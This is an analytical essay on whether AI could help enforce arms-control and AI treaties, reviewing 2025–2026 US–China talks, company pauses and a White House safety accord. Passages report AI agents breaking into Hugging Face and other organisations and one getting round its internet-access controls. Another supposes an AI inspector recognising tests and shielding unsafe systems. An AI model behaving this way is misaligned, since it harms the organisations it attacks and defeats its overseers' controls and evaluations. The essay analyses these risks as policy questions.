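President Trump proposed the first of these uses to the UN in September 2025, when he called for AI to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Invisible Inspectors*, a newsletter essay that welcomes the plan, reports that the State Department later described specific applications at meetings in Geneva. The essay predicted that the plan would be a centrepiece of the convention's next review conference.

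The essay describes a system in which AI would do six kinds of monitoring. It would search public DNA databases for signs of engineering, and scientific papers and patents for research that could become dangerous. It would track orders for DNA and laboratory equipment, read sensors in air and water, trace funding, and use epidemic models to tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. A great advantage is that most of this needs no access to a rival's buildings. However, the system would miss a careful government that published nothing and made its own DNA.

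Little has come of the proposal so far. In September 2026, a year after the speech, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *Trump-Xi Summit* on the day Trump met President Xi. The commentary still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) noted on 1 November that the convention still had no independent body to verify compliance. Later that month, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued about what any new measures should cover.

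The White House was also poorly equipped to lead the effort. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, citing an August 2026 Washington Post report, says that about 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House at the end of President Biden's term, but that under Trump there were periods when nobody worked on it full time.

A one-year delay is short for Geneva, where the last attempt to agree on inspections lasted six years and failed. Still, it is some evidence that better tools are not enough. The United States rejected inspections in 2001 partly because it believed they would not catch cheats. AI might make cheating easier to detect, but states would still have to negotiate the rules, pay for the system and agree to be inspected.

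### Promises that nobody can take back

A state that could prove it was keeping an agreement today might still break it tomorrow. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make promises binding. Two countries with automated armies might build the terms of a treaty into the software that controls those armies, in a way that each could verify. Or they might set up independent systems to enforce an agreement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "treaty bots".

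In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a state gains 1 by building a weapon whatever its rival does, so a treaty bot could make restraint the better choice by imposing any penalty greater than 1 for building. But the penalty has to grow with the payoff for building alone. If being the only owner of superintelligence were worth 20 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 17.

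The enforcer therefore needs control of something very valuable that the state cannot take back, such as the power supply to its data centres. A government commits itself to very little if it can switch the treaty bot off or rewrite it, but giving up that ability means giving up part of its sovereignty. The Baruch Plan would have required a similar concession in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. AI might be more impartial than an international authority, but states would still have to be willing to give it that power.

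Binding promises are also dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement might last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it. They also note that a country could irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, which might deter attackers. But a perfectly binding threat would leave no room for someone like Stanislav Petrov to judge that a warning was false.

### One power at the top

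Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world in which a single decision-maker at the highest level can settle the problems that separate states cannot. That decision-maker could be a world government, a dominant country or an AI. It would have no rival to race, and it could stop countries from building weapons in roughly the way a national government stops its provinces from raising armies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways that fast technological growth could lead to a global government. The major powers might agree to create one, or one country or coalition might become more powerful than everyone else combined. Only the second would make agreement unnecessary. An agreed world government would require more of states than any arms treaty has, so anyone who is pessimistic about treaties should be more pessimistic about this.

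Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a version of this in 2024. He wanted the United States to win the AI race, use some of its lead to work on safety and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack before the Americans succeed. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

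The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a dominant country could not remove the nuclear danger by force, even though that was its reason for building the AI. If he is wrong, the other nuclear powers have a strong reason to attack while they still can.

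A singleton might also govern badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, because no competitor would threaten it and AI officials, unlike human ones, need never change their minds. A tyranny that lasted this way would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who defends a singleton has to count this risk in addition to the risk of losing control.

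### The forum essay and its critics

The boldest form of the reply relies on persuasion. *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* (Macias, 2023) argues that humanity should gamble on AGI because it cannot live with nuclear weapons for ever. Macias considers two ways out. The first, "organic stabilisation", is that countries become less warlike as they grow richer, because conquest is less profitable when wealth comes from education and technology instead of land, and because trade gives ruling classes a stake in one another's countries. He thinks this has proved too fragile, which leaves the second, technology.

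In his account, AGI would be the "definitive governance tool". Its foresight and lack of national interests would give it great political legitimacy. Countries that followed its lead would gain a decisive advantage, so others would presumably have to follow or fall behind. He believes the hardest alignment problem is getting human groups to agree, and that AGI could solve it.

Jackson Wagner, who wrote the longest reply, questions the arithmetic. He finds a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war believable, which adds up to about 15 per cent over thirty years. But he thinks the danger from AI over the same period might easily be greater, and that AI is more likely than nuclear war to kill everybody. He also rejects the argument from the empty sky, because astronomers would not see alien AIs coming if they expanded at close to the speed of light.

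Macias answers that survival is not enough. He argues that a nuclear war would leave military dictatorships and failed states, and that if recovery took 1,000 years while a major war came every 150, civilisation would never recover. Sooner or later, one of these regimes would build AGI for war. He concludes that the Western democracies should build it first, as soon as possible. Wagner agrees that a permanent pause would eventually fail, but expects the West to still be ahead after the decade of safety research he wants.

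Wagner hopes for better institutions, but Macias asks how anyone would export them to Russia, China and North Korea against "entrenched and ruthless political elites". Wagner replies that competition forced China and Russia to give up central planning, although he admits that democracy's advantages over autocracy are smaller. Macias's question also applies to a governing AGI. Competition might spread its economic advice too, but a dictator could accept the advice that made his country richer and ignore the advice to disarm or step down.

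MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason for doubt. Governments could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology, and they might treat AI the same way. Being non-human would not in itself make an AGI neutral, because somebody has to build it, and Rendall and colleagues expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests.

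### Which comes first

All these proposals work only if AI helps before the race produces a system that could escape control. The AI that helps must already be trustworthy, and rival states must accept its judgments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare now even for problems that many expect aligned superintelligence to solve. Some dangers will come before that help does, and institutions and treaties may take years to negotiate even when superintelligence is available. If research speeds up tenfold but people do not, decisions get worse. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

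A hypothetical timeline shows why this matters. Suppose that at a steady pace of research, AI that can monitor dangerous projects is ready in two years, and a system that could escape control becomes possible in seven. Negotiating a treaty and installing the monitors takes three years. Now suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI research but does not speed up diplomacy.

| | Monitoring AI ready | Treaty in force | Dangerous system possible | Result |
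|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady pace** | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Two years to spare |
| **Race** | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 3.5 | Six months too late |
| **Race, with talks starting now** | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Six months to spare |
| **Steady pace, but only superintelligence can monitor** | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 7 | Circular |

The reply succeeds in the first row. The race brings the monitoring AI forward by one year but the danger by three and a half years, so hurrying, as Macias recommends, makes the monitoring AI arrive too late. The third row supports MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want governments to start slow work early and developers to speed up the useful kinds of AI. A few months could determine whether the monitoring AI arrives in time.

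In the last row, states need the treaty to build the system safely, but they can't get the treaty without the system. Somebody would have to build the first superintelligence without an agreement and hope it was safe. If it was, it might help restrain later builders, but the defender would be relying on the careful leader again.

A modest agreement could break the circle. If the two leading countries stopped their largest training runs for three years, which satellites and power meters could roughly confirm, the countries just behind them would have time to install better monitors. This seems to be the most promising way to use AI, but the first agreement would have to succeed without much help from it. Anyone pessimistic about arms control must explain why rivals who cannot limit warheads would manage that.

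An AI inspector becomes harder to trust as it becomes more capable. Engineers can test a narrow program by hiding violations in practice sites and counting how many it finds. A system clever enough to govern the world might recognise the test, and if its goals were wrong, it could use its position as inspector to protect other unsafe systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human supervision quickly breaks down once AI surpasses people's ability to notice bad behaviour. The more work a plan gives to AI, the more it assumes that alignment is already solved.

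Even a correct verdict may not settle a dispute. In 2017 an international team found that Syria's government had used sarin in Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. An AI inspector would face similar suspicion, especially if one of the rivals had built it. *The Invisible Inspectors* tests its method on the origin of Covid-19, focusing on the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It's hard to imagine Beijing accepting the result. Each country could train its own inspector, but then they would need a way to settle disagreements between the inspectors.

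The best time for a bargain may also pass before AI can enforce it, because by then the leading state may be too confident of winning to want one. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the United States and China could agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power is better than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Suppose that doubling a state's share makes it only about 1.4 times as satisfied. Half the world's power is then worth about 71 per cent as much as all of it, so a state with an even chance of winning should accept an equal split, but a state that is 90 per cent sure of winning should refuse.

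### Help that does not need a superintelligence

Most of the tasks in the plan for the Biological Weapons Convention involve searching large amounts of data for patterns. Today's AI can do some of this, and somewhat better versions could do more. If ordinary AI can make weapons treaties easier to verify, nobody has to build superintelligence for that purpose, which weakens the claim that it is necessary.

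In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose that ordinary monitoring AI raises the chances of weapons limits and of an AI agreement from 0.1 to 0.5. Building advanced AI still adds to the risk, and the chance of an AI agreement needed to justify building it rises from about 0.64 to about 0.82, because the world without advanced AI has become safer.

The defender can reply that monitoring will do more for AI agreements than for weapons agreements, since data centres are easier to watch than germ laboratories, and that may well be true. But no treaty monitor can stop every small group with a pathogen, and some countries will refuse to be watched at all. These limits suggest that ordinary AI will do too little, so the defender still needs a superintelligence, which would have to arrive safely before there is an agreement to make it safe.

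AI could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very fast technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. They think even a full nuclear war with today's arsenals would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that such a winter would be much more likely if a vastly larger industrial economy multiplied the number of warheads. The case for using advanced AI to reduce the nuclear danger therefore has to account for the years in which AI could increase that danger first.

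## What have states and companies agreed on AI so far?

Rivals would have to reach a first agreement without AI's help before an AI could police treaties. The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, and the leading companies have also made promises. This short record can be compared with that of arms control.

An agreement on AI can reach one of four levels:

1. **Talk.** The parties exchange views and promise to go on doing so.
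2. **Notification.** They promise to tell each other about certain events, such as accidents.
3. **Pledge without checks.** They promise to do something or avoid it, but nobody else can confirm that they have.
4. **Verified limit.** They restrict what they build or do, and the others can check.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed a stricter test in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, so even a solemn promise is shallow if it requires no change. States keep most of their treaties, but Downs and colleagues suspect that this is often because the treaties require little.

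### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. Officials met in Geneva the following May to begin work on it, but four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips.

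Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to restrict a technology. So the first serious talks on AI failed because of suspicion. The Soviet Union was similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan, which the Americans also proposed while they were ahead.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan calls this "a breaking of the seal". It required very little change from either side, because American policy had required a human in every launch decision since at least 2022, and there was no sign that Xi planned to hand the decision to a machine. Neither side can check the other's compliance. The pledge also allows AI to analyse the warnings a leader sees before deciding, and such warnings can be false, as Stanislav Petrov's was.

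Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it did not seem interested.

### After Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic developed a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public because hackers could have exploited it. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel between them. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

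Within days, Trump and Xi had met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Two leading powers give up little by agreeing to keep a weapon from everyone else. The NPT began with a similar bargain, although its nuclear members at least promised to pursue disarmament.

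When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China both promised a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the government texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text refers to AI, while the White House text refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for all AI and does not mean that the two sides are discussing superintelligence in particular.

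The channel won't be useful until both governments know what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026.

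Domestic AI rules in the United States are unfinished. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one member of Congress was still rewriting a bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents.

A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

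Chernobyl is probably the best precedent for the channel. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted a convention that obliges members to tell one another about nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

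### Shenzhen and the new chip rules

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been more useful than most of what came before, because safety inspections depend on shared tests.

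Bessent afterwards announced something different, an understanding that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

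The military pledge, if real, covers far more than the nuclear one from Lima, but the evidence for it is one American official's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention military systems.

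The Czech article also raises the question of what would count as human involvement. A commander might approve a whole operation, or might have to confirm every strike. Neither government has said which, or how anyone would monitor compliance. The temptation to rush human review is strong because a faster decision can win a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI partly for this speed, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within two seconds would technically be keeping the pledge, and a foreign inspector could hardly distinguish this from careful review.

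Unverified promises between the United States and China have a poor record. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised not to hack companies for trade secrets. Such attacks seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues report that the department also added seven South-East Asian companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November. One of them, Megaspeed, already faced allegations of helping China to obtain advanced chips. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

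The two governments have made no promises about chips, so none of this breaks an agreement, but it shows how limited their cooperation is. Neither has offered to slow AI development. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI and wants more data centres in the United States, while China is trying to narrow the American lead and build its own chips.

The dispute over chips derailed the Geneva talks in 2024, but it is encouraging that in 2026 the leaders met and made promises on AI despite new chip rules that same week. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that keeping chips out of the AI talks would help, and both sides may have come to agree.

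The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their attention there between AI, tariff cuts and a trade truce that will end on 10 January, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the companies have promised

Relying on a careful leader in AI works only if companies keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic made the best known of these promises in 2023, when it said it would pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

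In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic's new policy comes close to stating this as a rule. The new policy is perhaps more honest than the old one, since a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives no reassurance. But the change shows that a company can rewrite its own promise when it becomes hard to keep.

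Calls for restraint nevertheless grew louder over the summer. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

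Among his rivals, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns. So Anthropic's largest rival quickly promised to match the easiest step, but the second, which would require companies to slow down together, remained a proposal. Competitors that agreed to limit what they produce might also break antitrust law unless the government allowed it.

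Some companies have paused work on their own. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped more of its training after an agent got round the controls on its internet access, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for release in October.

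These pauses cost the companies money and delayed their work, so by Downs and colleagues' test they go deeper than anything the two governments have done. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a race cannot go on forever when the risk is high. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. The pauses came after accidents, and waiting for an accident is a poor way to prevent loss of control.

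### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It asks each company for four layers of protection, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
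- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, although the companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. It does not limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build it.

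Trump's officials have since tried to give it some substance. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed deadlines with the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have its own minimum standards for its controls by 31 January, when its board committee should also have met. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards have to exist.

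The accord is still an improvement. An outside auditor may notice problems that a company's own staff miss or would rather not report, and a board that has read a warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the accord does not let rivals check each other, because each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its own board. Google learns nothing about OpenAI that would make it safe for Google to slow down, and no Chinese company has signed.

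### Sorting the agreements by depth

| Agreement | Level | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Woodside and Geneva talks, 2023–24** | Talk | A shared view of what to discuss |
| **Nuclear launch pledge, November 2024** | Pledge without checks | Any real sacrifice |
| **US–China dialogue, May and September 2026** | Talk | Any commitment beyond talking |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Notification, once it works | A threshold for reporting |
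| **Military pledge, November 2026** | Pledge without checks | A written text |
| **"Joint guardrails", November 2026** | Talk | Content |
| **Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause** | Pledge without checks | Protection against a rewrite |
| **Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI** | Pledge, with outsiders watching | A limit for them to check |
| **White House accord, September 2026** | Pledge, with checks that each company arranges | Legal force and a common standard |

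The companies' own pauses are not in the table because they are not agreements. Nothing in it is a verified limit.

This is roughly what the consistency objection predicts. The two causes that best fit the failures of arms control are states' fear for their survival and the difficulty of checking a ban. Both stand in the way of a verified limit on the most powerful AI, but neither prevents states from talking, warning each other about accidents or renouncing things they never wanted to do.

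Safe AI would probably need that fourth level, at least if several countries or companies could each cause a catastrophe. Unchecked pledges might be enough if both governments were so frightened of AI that they needed little confidence in each other. Trump does not sound that frightened. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and needed watching.

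### Two ways to read three years

The speed of the agreement between the United States and China is one reason for hope. In May 2026 experts saw almost no American support for formal talks, but by the end of September the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Washington and Moscow did not set up their hotline until June 1963, almost fourteen years after the first Soviet bomb and eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) think the AI channel may matter more in the long run than the summit's trade deals. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, but reported analysts' view that working groups can keep disputes from escalating.

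China's language has changed too. Its delegates in Geneva treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry, but in Shenzhen Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news agency statement carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This might be diplomatic politeness, but if it is more than that, China has moved closer to the fear that a trust dilemma requires.

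A skeptical reading is that the governments moved quickly because they were agreeing to so little. Mythos frightened them mainly as a tool for hackers, which gives them reason to keep it from criminals and smaller states but little reason to restrain their own laboratories. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and Trager found that, for much the same reason, it is hard to get a close rival to stop competing in exchange for concessions.

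The only restrictions with legal force are American. US chip rules bind companies and carry penalties, and Lau and colleagues report growing support among both Republicans and Democrats for writing stricter ones into law. The Los Angeles Times explains that Beijing can argue that the race for artificial general intelligence is an American project and that the Americans should stop it. Daniel Remler, an American official who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the race as it claims. He thinks it has fallen behind because it is short of computing power. If he is right, China has a strong reason to ask for concessions and little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

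The doubtful reading describes the agreements better, but the lack of a verified limit is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Suppose that rivals who will eventually reach such a limit have a 20 per cent chance of doing so within three years of their first talks. Someone who first put the chance of a lasting AI agreement at 64 per cent, the figure the pessimist about weapons needed earlier, should lower it only to about 59 per cent after three years without one. If the three-year chance were 50 per cent instead, the estimate should fall to about 47 per cent.

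The record gives no reason to start at 64. The defender needs evidence that states treat AI differently from warheads. So far, states have talked about AI, set up a line for emergencies and rejected limits that would lock in a rival's lead, as they did with nuclear weapons in the early years.

The nuclear powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which needed no inspectors, less than two months after the hotline agreement, but took almost nine years to agree on the first cap on missiles. The closest AI equivalent of the test ban would be an agreement to leave the largest data centres idle, but the September texts provide only for talks and an emergency line. If AI follows the missile timetable instead, the first verified limit would come in about 2035.
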